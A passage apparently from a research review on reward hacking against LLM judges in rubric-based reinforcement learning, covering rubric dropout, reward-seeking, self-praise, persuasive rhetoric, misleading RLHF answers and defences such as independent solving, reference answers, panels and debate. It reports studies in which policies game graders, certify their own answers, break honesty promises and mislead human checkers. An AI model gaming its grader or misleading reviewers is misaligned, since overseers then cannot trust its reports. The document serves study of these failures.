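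Stopping early would have helped more than dropout. The policy trained without dropout scored 67.5% at its peak, about ten points above the late average of the best dropout run. A developer who can occasionally check the policy with a stronger judge could stop near that peak, and the self-internalization gap might identify a similar point without a stronger judge. Dropout is more useful to a developer who has neither signal, or who needs to keep training for another reason.

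The smaller gains in medicine may be due to chance, because most settings had only one run. The exception was the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, which had two runs with ordinary 50% dropout. Their late scores were 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout, so two runs of the same method differed by more than any gain from dropout in medicine. The evidence from ResearchQA is stronger, because both dropout rates helped at all three model sizes.

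### Why dropping criteria might help

Randomly dropping half the criteria at each training step does not change which answers score higher on average. Suppose answer X beats a rival on one criterion with a weight of 4, and answer Y beats the same rival on four criteria with a weight of 1 each. Both lead by 4 points on the full rubric, and by an average of 2 points when each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped. But X loses its whole lead in half of the steps, while Y does so in only one step in 16.

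The difference is in the noise. If $f$ is the chance of dropping a criterion, and the answer beats its rival on criteria with weights $w_k$, then the variance of its lead is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2$$

This comes to 4 for X and 1 for Y. Training should therefore reinforce broad improvements more steadily than a trick that satisfies a single criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this only as an intuition, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which complicates the calculation.

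That division matters in the example with the eight answers. If the summary criterion is dropped, all eight get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them. If it stays, the answers with summaries get the full +1.62. With 50% dropout, the policy would still learn to write summaries, but only about half as fast.

Dropping too many criteria is harmful. With 60% dropout, the late medical score was half a point lower than with none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters. Giving extra weight to the criteria on which the answers differed most also did worse than leaving the rubric alone, with a late score of 27.0%. Those may be the criteria the policy is learning to exploit.

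### Near-duplicate criteria

Random dropping works poorly when several criteria cover the same requirement. Three criteria in the elbow rubric concern the upper age limit. If each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped in only 12.5% of steps (0.5³). In the other 87.5%, at least one remains and can still reward the same behavior. In practice the method drops a fixed number of criteria, and if it drops 8 of the 16, the chance of losing all three is 10%.

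Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore use Block Dropout, which groups criteria with similar wording and drops or keeps each group as a whole. The age-limit requirement then disappears about half the time. Block Dropout had a higher late gold score than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of subject and model size, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain, for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, is the least reliable because it compares the second run of each method, and ordinary dropout was ahead by 1.1 points in the first runs.

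### Learning what graders want

Changing the criteria makes a particular shortcut less reliable, but a policy could learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader probably rewards and producing that. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves just like one that tries to do the task well, as long as the grader rewards good work.

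To separate the two, they changed what the model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same o3 checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

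A checkpoint from late in o3's reinforcement learning broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. During training, the model apparently became much more responsive to its beliefs about the grader. Its tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose on average across 14 coding tests, though the strength of the trend varied. These checkpoints came from a run that trained only capabilities, not safety, so the rates don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

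The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not replicate the result. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the finding for o3, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model seek reward.

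Reward-seeking would make hiding the rubric less useful, because a model that can guess well what graders reward doesn't need to read the criteria. More varied training may not prevent reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues argue that developers usually fix a wrongly learned goal by adding training situations in which that goal and the right one conflict. A competent reward-seeker guesses what the grader rewards in the new situations too, so it keeps scoring well and training doesn't correct its goal.

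Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common in training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar hypothesis with a toy model in which enough variety in training made reward-seeking dominant, even when it started out very rare. One reader commented that this result depends on reward-seeking transferring between environments more easily than the model learns the separate skills.

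This is a possible objection to Rubric Dropout, though probably not a strong one. Dropout draws its subsets from the same rubric and leaves the average preference between answers unchanged, so it adds much less variety than a new kind of task would. Still, a policy that wrote whatever LLM judges generally like would do well on every subset, and Claude's gold score would not reveal the problem if Claude shared GPT-4o-mini's tastes. Yang, Guo and colleagues did not test for reward-seeking, and their largest policy was far smaller than a frontier model. For policies of that size, the gain on ResearchQA is better evidence of whether dropout helps than a prediction about varied training in general.

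### The case for showing the rubric

Some criteria are what the user wants. Someone who asks for a 200-word explanation for a ten-year-old has put two criteria in the prompt, and following them isn't cheating. Hiding such requirements makes the grading less fair. If a rubric demands something that the prompt doesn't mention and a sensible reader wouldn't expect, the policy can satisfy it only by guessing what the grader checks for. A developer who wants to discourage reward-seeking should avoid rewarding such guesses.

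People can also check criteria they can read. A doctor who saw the elbow rubric would quickly notice that it rewards a fixed heading and repeated phrases that no parent needs. Mahmoud and colleagues had the rubrics, so they could see that 90% of the weight was on adding things. If a rubric is secret, outsiders have to trust whoever wrote it, and users of the chatbot it shaped can't object to what it rewards.

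Developers can publish a rubric for people to inspect without putting it in the policy's prompt, although it may end up in later models' training data. Showing the rubric to the policy is riskier because, besides letting the policy copy it, this may draw the policy's attention to being graded. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that one kind of alignment training generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

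A developer can decide what to hide criterion by criterion, stating requirements in the question and hiding facts that would give away the answer. The bicarbonate question asked only how much the patient should get, but reply B lost 4 of the 17 rubric points for not explaining why the dose was so low. If the question had asked for the working and the reason for the dose, that deduction would have been fair, and the figures of 780 and 150 mEq could have stayed hidden.

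## Why persuasive content gets past isolation

A developer can run the judge where the policy has no access, put random markers around the answer, strip its formatting and keep the rubric secret. If all of this works, the judge follows no instructions in the answer. But it still has to grade the answer, and the answer's content can mislead it. Persuasion here means ordinary content that raises the verdict above what the answer deserves without giving the judge any instructions.

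The argument that isolation can't stop persuasion has four premises:

1. A judge has to let an answer's content affect its verdict.
2. The judge wrongly accepts some answers that are ordinary and well formed.
3. A filter that keeps everything the judge needs for grading lets those answers through.
4. Training or selection based on the verdict favors the answers that the judge accepts, including the wrong ones.

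If these are true, isolation can't remove the error, because the error lies in how the judge evaluates text it has to read. The argument doesn't rule out reducing the error, though, and a judge that accepts 1% of wrong answers is much better than one that accepts 10%.

The first premise doesn't hold when the judge sees only a number and compares it with a reference number. The text around the number then can't persuade the judge, but a program could make the comparison, so the task hardly needs a language model. In an essay or a medical explanation, the sentences that might persuade the judge are often the ones that might deserve credit.

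### Style, self-praise and false argument

Researchers use "persuasion" to mean several different things. The embellished version of reply D to the bicarbonate question had an example of each: a dose in bold, a description of the reply as thorough and expert, and a claim that replacing the whole deficit in four hours is safe.

Bold type is a style feature, like length, tone and confident wording. A judge may favor it, as people sometimes do. The line about being thorough is a claim about the answer's own quality, which a grader can ignore without missing anything. The claim about safety is a false argument about the subject, and a grader must consider it because deciding whether it is true is part of the task.

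A developer can often filter out style and self-praise, or add a criterion against them. The point about isolation applies fully only to false arguments, but most experiments on LLM judges have tested style and self-praise.

### Rhetoric added to wrong solutions

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, had GPT-4o write deliberately flawed solutions to questions from six maths benchmarks. Human reviewers checked the solutions, and 14 LLM judges scored them from 0 to 5. The researchers then added short persuasive texts to the solutions without changing the maths. These texts used seven rhetorical techniques, which were flattery, pity, mentioning an expert's approval ("authority"), claiming that most people agree ("majority"), suggesting that the judge has approved similar reasoning before ("consistency"), asking it to recognize the effort that went into the solution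 ("reciprocity"), and appealing to its role as a logical model ("identity").

The study reports average gains of 0.9% to 3.6%, depending on the technique, but these averages include only cases where the score rose. The table uses the published scores for three of the judges to give the average change over all six benchmarks, including cases where the score fell.

| Technique | GPT-3.5 Turbo (%) | Qwen2.5-72B (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
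|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | +4.9 | +4.0 | +1.7 |
| Reciprocity | +2.6 | +2.6 | +1.6 |
| Identity | +4.6 | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Authority | +4.6 | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| Flattery | +0.5 | +0.9 | −1.1 |
| Majority | +0.6 | −0.4 | −4.5 |
| Pity | −1.2 | −1.7 | −1.8 |

Most of the techniques made GPT-4o stricter or had no effect on it. The largest gain for Qwen2.5-72B was 4%, or about 0.14 points on the five-point scale. Under GRPO, such small effects can still matter when the answers are otherwise alike.

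The wrong solutions scored well without any rhetoric, averaging 4.1 out of 5 from GPT-3.5 Turbo, 3.4 from Qwen2.5-72B and 3.0 from GPT-4o. They may have deserved some of that credit, since a solution with one mistake can be mostly sound. But the judges gave far more credit for the flawed maths than for any rhetoric added to it.

Hwang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-14B compare pairs of solutions, with the techniques added to one solution in each pair. Consistency raised that solution's win rate from 36% to 42%. The other solution's win rate barely changed, so most of the extra wins had been ties. When the same judge scored solutions one at a time, consistency alone raised scores by 1.6% to 3.4%, while consistency and identity together raised them by 5.8% to 10.6%.

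Telling this judge to ignore attempts at persuasion weakened some techniques but not others. Asking it to reason step by step tended to make the bias worse, because the persuasive language then appeared in the judge's justification.

The texts were fixed templates, and the newest judge was from April 2025. Subramanian's fake references also swayed Opus 5.5, which is some evidence that later judges still respond to signs of authority.

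### Answers that certify themselves

A constant response of self-praise failed on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the judge compared it with a full answer, but a policy in training can do much better with self-praise. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained policies on science questions, with Qwen3-32B scoring each answer against a rubric. In one setup, they first fine-tuned the policy on answers from a larger model that could see the rubric and was told to maximize its score. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the policy's answers for mentioning the rubric or describing their own correctness, structure or length.

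One question asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The policy wrote that its answer included the derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria, and the judge gave the answer full marks.

The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, telling it not to give credit for bare claims and to quote the text that satisfied each content criterion. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Almost all of the drop came from the judge's new verdicts, and checking the quotations lowered the score by only another 0.018. So the judge could notice the missing content. The original template asked only for true or false on each criterion, with no explanation, which apparently made it easy to accept a claim in place of the content.

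The false credit also weakened the training signal. For 41.2% of the questions, all eight answers in the group got full marks on the rubric, so the score could not be used to tell a real derivation from a description of one.

In a separate run, the larger model had no instruction to maximize its score, and the policy instead learned to write instructions for an answer rather than the answer itself. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it told the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss performance, and earned full marks. By step 896, a simple rule flagged 42.6% of its answers as such outlines. Regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. A criterion that mentioned only self-praise would have missed these answers.

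### Criteria against self-praise

Developers have run into the same problem in larger systems. *AdvancedIF* (2025) describes training Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions, with another copy of the model as the verifier. Early in the project, the model being trained began claiming in its responses that it had followed all the instructions or that its response was perfect.

The developers trained the verifier on human judgments, which raised its F1 agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728. They also added two criteria to every rubric, one requiring the response to be free of odd artifacts such as long self-evaluations and one requiring its last sentence to be complete. The policy earned a reward only if it met every criterion. *AdvancedIF* reports that this fully solved the problem in its experiments, although the evidence is qualitative.

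Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, took a more general approach. In early training runs, their policy, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. They collected the answers with suspiciously high rewards, sorted the recurring tricks into categories, and wrote a separate rubric to detect them. In later training stages, failing such a check could cancel the credit from all other criteria. They report that this prevented sudden jumps in reward and let them train for longer, but the rubric covers only tricks that someone has already noticed.

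These criteria work because a judge can recognize self-praise without knowing anything about the subject. A criterion that forbids false arguments does not have this advantage, because the judge would have to identify a false argument to apply it, and a judge that could do so reliably would not have been persuaded by the argument.

A ban on self-praise also misses some empty content. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that safety statements, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, carried 8.4% of the weight in the rubrics Mahmoud and colleagues used. A policy can satisfy these with a standard disclaimer, without assessing the patient's safety. The disclaimer is true and harmless, and it makes no claim about the answer.

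### Wrong answers that people accept

The clearest evidence that training can produce more convincing false arguments comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small models with reinforcement learning and asked people to check the models' answers from before and after the training.

The first task was to choose one of two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argue for it. The reward came from a model trained on human ratings, either of similar arguments or of ordinary chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena. The second task was to write a program, and the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how people in a pilot study had checked programs. Thirty-five experienced readers graded the answers, with three minutes per question, and 10 students who knew Python graded the programs,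 with ten minutes per program. Graders earned more for correct verdicts.

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their answers. The table shows how often people accepted the model's answers to questions it got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
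| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The graders used the full three minutes for the reading questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they did not become careless.

The trained reading model quoted selectively and invented evidence, including statistics. The untrained model invented evidence too, but some of it was irrelevant or made no sense. The trained model also argued consistently for its wrong choice, whereas the untrained model sometimes defended one option and then chose the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer of the obvious errors that graders looked for first. Its wrong programs could pass all of a grader's tests, even though the model had never seen them.

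Models trained on the true answers instead misled people much less often with their wrong answers. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning alone, made the models more misleading.

Isolation would not have helped these graders, who knew their job was to check the answer and were not following hidden instructions. An LLM judge, by contrast, has no three-minute limit and can process the whole passage in seconds. The models were also small and are now old. But LLM judges have a similar weakness. DeepSeek's reasoning made the judges tested by Tu, Ni and Bi much more likely to accept its wrong answers.

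### What rewriting can remove

One objection to the third premise is that a filter could rewrite every answer in plain, neutral language before the judge sees it. A good rewriting model could remove appeals to the judge's past decisions and boasts about meeting the rubric, and give all answers the same tone, which would deal with much of the content described so far. Neither Hwang and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues tested such a filter, but nothing in their results suggests that rhetoric or style would have to get through one.

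An invented statistic, like the false dose in the bicarbonate answer, is harder to filter. The judge may still accept it if the filter keeps it, but removing every statistic would leave correct answers without their support. Removing only the invented ones is a grading decision, so the filter needs a way to check them as much as the judge does, such as a search tool or an opponent in a debate.

Rewriting may even help a false argument by making it sound more certain, as paraphrases often did in the study by Belem and colleagues. A rewriting model could also fix the inconsistencies that helped people spot the untrained model's wrong answers in the reading task.

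### Better judges and repeated attempts

Better judges make fewer mistakes. On JudgeBench, for example, Opus 5.5 made fewer than the cheaper Haiku 5.5. But a low error rate on single answers is less reassuring when the policy gets many attempts. Some systems have a model write several answers and return the one the judge scores highest, and GRPO reinforces the highest-scoring answers in each group.

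Suppose all the answers to a question are wrong, and the judge accepts each one with probability $f$, independently of the others. The chance that it accepts at least one of $n$ answers is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

| False-positive rate | 1 answer (%) | 16 answers (%) | 64 answers (%) | 256 answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 81 | 99.9 | 100 |
| 1% | 1 | 15 | 47 | 92 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 1.6 | 6 | 23 |

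A judge that accepts 10% of wrong answers will accept at least one of sixteen wrong answers 81% of the time. Reducing the rate to 1% lowers this to 15%, but someone who can make 256 attempts will still get at least one wrong answer accepted 92% of the time.

This result depends on the assumption of independence. If a judge instead accepted every wrong answer to 10% of the questions and rejected every wrong answer to the rest, sixteen attempts at a question would be no more likely than one to get a wrong answer accepted. GRPO training would also get no signal from the groups in which every answer passed. Real judges are probably somewhere between these two cases, because wrong answers to the same question often share a mistake.

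The share of accepted answers that are wrong also depends on how often the policy is right. Suppose the judge accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. If the policy is right half the time, about 9% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it is right only 10% of the time, 47% are wrong. With a false-positive rate of 1%, those shares fall to 1% and 8%. Since GRPO gives the same advantage to every accepted answer in a group, nearly half the reinforcement on hard questions could go to wrong answers when the false-positive rate is 10%.

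A false-positive rate measured before training can also underestimate the rate afterward. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the human graders were equally capable throughout, but they accepted far more wrong answers after the models had trained on an imitation of human judgment. A developer who replaces a weak judge with a strong one should expect fewer errors at the start, but still has to measure whether the rate rises during training.

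### Quality, bias and noise

In an ordinary training run, it is hard to tell how much of a rising score comes from better answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat the judge's score as the sum of three parts:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's true quality, $B$ is the effect of the judge's biases, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. A policy can learn to increase $B$ but not $\epsilon$. They define reward hacking as a rise in the average of $B$ while true quality stays flat or falls.

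Nobody can observe these parts separately in a real judge, so the researchers built an environment, called CHERRL, in which they add the bias themselves. One judge scores the answer against the rubric as usual. A second checks only whether the answer has a certain feature, and adds a bonus if it does:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b$$

The value of $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main runs. An answer that the ordinary judge scores 0.4 would get 0.9 if it praised itself. Training uses the biased score, while the researchers record the unbiased one.

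The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, HealthBench and the instruction-following tasks in VerInstruct. Both judges used Qwen3.5-27B. Each run had one of four biases: for particular words, a tone with blessing phrases, self-praise or a fixed format. The onset is the step at which the gap between the two scores and the frequency of the favored feature among high-scoring answers had both passed a threshold.

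| Dataset and bias | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Test score after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench, format | None | – | – |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
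| VerInstruct, tone | None | – | – |

The first group was tested on HealthBench and the second on IFBench, another instruction-following benchmark. Without an added bias, training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8% to 47.4% and the IFBench score from 31.7% to 33.3%. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs, and always did worse on the test than the policy trained without the added bias. Both self-praise runs ended with test scores well below the untrained model's.

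The odds ratio compares how often good and bad answers had the feature during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means that the feature was more common in bad answers. Within each dataset, the policy took longer to find biases with lower odds ratios. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that a feature of good answers becomes more common as good answers do, while ordinary learning at first does little to reinforce self-praise. Six runs are too few to confirm this, but it would explain why the policy took so long to find self-praise, even though it could write it 95% of the time when asked.

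A bonus of 0.5 is much larger than the effects that Hwang and colleagues measured. A smaller bonus delayed exploitation but did not prevent it. For particular words on HealthBench, exploitation began at step 70 with $\alpha = 1.0$, step 91 with $\alpha = 0.5$ and step 133 with $\alpha = 0.3$.

The "unbiased" judge is still a language model with its own biases. On a small sample of answers, its scores differed from the researchers' by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores can therefore show that the policy exploited the added bias, but not that the rest of the score is true quality. Arena-Hard, another LLM-judged test, misleadingly gave the policy trained on VerInstruct with the self-praise bias a higher score (10.5) than the one trained without a bias (8.5).

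### When the policy never finds the bias

Training can favor a persuasive answer only if the policy sometimes writes one. In the two runs without reward hacking, the biased and unbiased scores stayed close. The judge's bonus was as large as in the other runs, but blessing phrases are rare in instruction-following answers, and rigid formats are rare in medical ones. Wang, Hao and colleagues think the policy would have found both with much longer training, but they did not test this. If a developer's run ends before then, the bias does no harm.

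How a policy is trained before reinforcement learning can make a large difference. Wang, Shi and colleagues compared their self-certifying policy with one prepared differently for the same reinforcement learning. This second policy wrote its own answers instead of copying complete ones from the larger model, which could see the rubric and supplied probabilities for each next token. After 600 steps with the same judge, the keyword search flagged only 1.7% of the second policy's answers, and regrading lowered its score from 0.894 to 0.889. The researchers suspect that the first policy picked up claims of compliance from the complete answers, and that reinforcement learning then made them more common.

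This is good evidence that a developer can prevent some persuasion without changing the judge, but weaker evidence about false arguments. The regrading was a check for claims without content, and a second judge in the study was instructed not to penalize ordinary mistakes or hallucinations as reward hacking. A derivation with real formulas and a wrong step could therefore pass as honest work.

A policy can also write a false argument without discovering a special trick. When it tries a question it can't yet solve, it writes wrong answers, and some will be more plausible than others. The objection that a policy may never find the persuasive answer is strong when that answer depends on an unusual phrase or format, but much weaker for plausible mistakes, which are most common on the hard questions that developers want to train on.

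Plausible mistakes are also harder to detect from outside. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that reads a training log and compares early answers with later ones, without access to the unbiased scores. It found all six cases of reward hacking, with a total error of 120 steps, and cost about five cents per run. The added biases left visible traces, such as a closing phrase that suddenly appeared everywhere. Wen and colleagues tried to detect wrong programs from a model's internal activity. Their method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on the model that had learned through ordinary training to mislead people.

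## Giving the judge evidence the policy did not write

When a judge has to read an answer that may mislead it, a developer can still give it other evidence. The judge can work out its own solution, run a program, look up a source or read another model's objections. The second premise of the persuasion argument is that the judge wrongly accepts some well-formed answers, and these methods make such mistakes rarer, though they don't isolate the judge. How well they work depends largely on how much of the evidence the policy can influence.

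### Solving the question before reading the answer

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had the small model Qwen3-4B answer grade-school maths questions and then judge its own answers without a reference answer. Zhou stopped the model from reasoning before it answered, which kept its accuracy low. Preference training then taught the model to write answers more like the ones it had accepted. After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of the answers to the test questions, up from 72%, but only 20% were correct, about the same as before.

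The table shows how often the same judge accepted the trained policy's wrong answers under four procedures.

| Procedure | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|
| Score the answer as shown | 90.6 |
| Recompute the result and reject if uncertain | 71.9 |
| Write down its own answer first, then compare | 1.2 |
| Solve the question without seeing the answer, then compare | 1.0 |

The second and third rates come from a sample of 128 questions, so 1.2% is roughly one wrong answer. The judge could solve 93% of the questions by itself, yet telling it to recompute helped little, probably because seeing the policy's answer influenced its calculation. Having the judge commit to its own answer first nearly eliminated the problem, even when the policy's answer was visible.

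Zhou gives a simple upper limit for this method. If the judge reaches its own answer independently and accepts only an exact match, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those questions:

$$\text{FPR} \le 1 - s$$

Here $s$ is the share of questions the judge solves correctly. The limit is 7% when $s$ is 93%, but it rises to 70% when $s$ is 30%, which is hardly any protection.

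A master key can't pass this check because it contains no result to match. When used as a training reward, a judge that solved each problem without seeing the answer accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The policy's accuracy stayed about the same, so the reward prevented hacking without teaching the policy much maths.

The maths test favored the method because the judge could reason and the policy could not. Zhou also tried it on programming problems, where a judge chose among 16 programs for each problem. The share of chosen programs that an 8-billion-parameter judge approved was 38 percentage points higher than the share that passed hidden tests. When the judge committed to its own solution first, this gap fell to 23 points. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points.

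The policy can still benefit from mistakes it shares with the judge. When the judge's solution is wrong, the judge rejects correct answers and rewards any that contain the same error. Using one solution for all the answers in a GRPO group can save compute, but if that solution is wrong, the judge misgrades the whole group.

An essay or a piece of advice has no single result to match, but a judge could still give a provisional verdict on the conclusion before reading the argument. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) suggests why this might help. Its 14 judges accepted 36–39% of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" when a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% when the added text did not support the answer. Ordinary explanations misled them about as much as deliberately persuasive ones. But two recent models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6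 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

### A trusted reference answer

A judge with a reference answer doesn't have to solve the question itself. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 policies against various judges that were given only the question and the solution, without a reference answer. When the smaller policy was trained against a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the judge's acceptance of its test answers rose from 57% to 91%, while their accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. None of the 12 policy-judge pairs gained more than four points in average accuracy at any checkpoint.

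When the reference answer alone determined the reward, the larger policy gained 5.4 points. The smaller policy had no detectable gain, so a correct reward does not guarantee that a policy will learn within 150 steps.

Where possible, a program should compare the answer with the reference, since judges that had the reference still accepted master keys. Even a perfect comparison checks only the result. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes science problems that models solved by a shortcut, such as narrowing down a number by bisection when the problem was meant to test analysis. Every step of such a solution can be correct, so checking for wrong steps doesn't reveal the shortcut.

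LLM judges can look for shortcuts directly, but they miss shortcuts on problems that are too hard for them and disagree about what counts as one. On the same 300 solutions, judges from the Gemini and Claude families each flagged about 26%, while GPT-5.2 flagged 46%.

### Running tests against a known solution

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, compared a judge's assessment of a test with the result of running the test. On 14 of the 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks audited, a patch that an attacking model wrote to be deliberately wrong passed all the existing tests.

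Rajan then tried to repair 11 weak tasks. One language model wrote new tests to catch the wrong patches, and an LLM judge read each test and decided whether it would work. Based on its decisions, 10 of the 11 tasks were repaired. But when Rajan ran eight of the approved tests, only one worked as intended. Six failed on the known correct solution. One of these required a function to decode HTML symbols, although the function is meant to encode them. The judge had correctly identified what the tests were supposed to check but had not detected that they were broken.

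In a second run, a program checked every new test against the correct solution before the judge read the test. Of the 105 tests with a clear result, 65 failed and would have penalized correct code. The judge never read those 65, so the best evidence that it misses such defects is still the small sample of eight.

Discarding the faulty tests without replacing them would have left only 3 tasks repaired. Letting the model try again raised the total to 9. The second run cost $3.60 in model fees, less than the $5.57 for the judge alone, although it also needed computing time to run the tests.

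The judge still decided whether each remaining test would catch the wrong patch. Running the test on that patch too would have shown this directly, so the figure of 9 repaired tasks may be too high.

This check works because the correct solution came from the software's maintainers. If a judge runs tests that the policy wrote, the policy can leave out the cases where its program fails. The policy can also tailor its program to any test it can predict.

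### Checking calculations and sources

Simple tools can catch errors that a judge misses. In one of Wang's examples, three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the policy gave the total as 31. A 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer, although a calculator would have returned 41.

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) presents a system in which a language model looks at the answers and decides whether to check their facts by web search, run their code or verify their maths. If none of these tools seems useful, the system falls back on an ordinary judge. A policy could exploit this by writing answers that don't trigger a check, for example by keeping its claims vague.

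A tool can also confirm a part of the answer that isn't in doubt. In reply D to the bicarbonate question, a calculator would confirm that 40 × 65 × 0.3 is 780. The dangerous error is the advice to give the full amount within four hours, and the judge would need a medical source to catch it.

Looking up citations would expose invented ones, such as the fake book references that changed many judges' verdicts in Subramanian's study. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a strict version of this check. A program compared each quotation with the original text and marked exact matches as verified, and the judge was told to trust only those.

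A verified quotation can still mislead if the policy picks it selectively, as the trained model did in the study by Wen and colleagues. The policy could also cite a real but unreliable web page. A judge depends less on the policy's selection if it runs its own search for evidence on the claim, in sources the developer has chosen. This takes more work, and the judge still has to decide whether a source supports the claim.

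### Judges from different model families

A panel of judges helps if its members make different mistakes. In practice their mistakes overlap, and a standard formula estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation between their errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labeling products in online shops, 21 judge configurations had an average correlation of 0.36, which makes them equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to less than 2.8 independent votes.

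Using judges from different model families helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. But *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven families were equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes and did not meaningfully outperform the best single judge. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes, so even a unanimous verdict was much weaker evidence than it seemed. The *SynthAVE* panel did outperform each of its members, so a panel can help, but a developer should compare the panel with its best judge before using it.

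Those figures come from fixed sets of examples. During training, the policy can exploit the overlap between judges. Zhou formed a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that accepted an answer only if all three accepted it. After a policy had trained against the Qwen judge alone, the panel accepted 55% of its wrong answers, up from 44%. When the panel provided the reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge not used in training rose from 56% to 85%, so the policy had learned to write errors that convinced judges in general. Committees did much better against the prompt injections in Maloyan and Namiot's tests.

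Letting judges discuss an answer can make their verdicts worse. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests that one judge's confident but mistaken argument can persuade the others, and that the first argument can dominate the discussion. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that in panels of similar judges, those in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. The pattern reversed in diverse panels.

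### An opponent that points out flaws

In debate, a second model argues against an answer, and the judge decides after reading both sides. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when an opponent is looking for errors.

Khan and colleagues tested this with questions about stories that the judges could not read. LLM judges were right 48% of the time without help, 54% after questioning a single adviser, and 76% after a debate between two models. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive lone advisers made them less accurate. But the debaters could quote text that the judges couldn't see. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tested tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate was little or no better than having the judge answer alone on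 those tasks, which are closer to the usual situation of a judge grading an answer.

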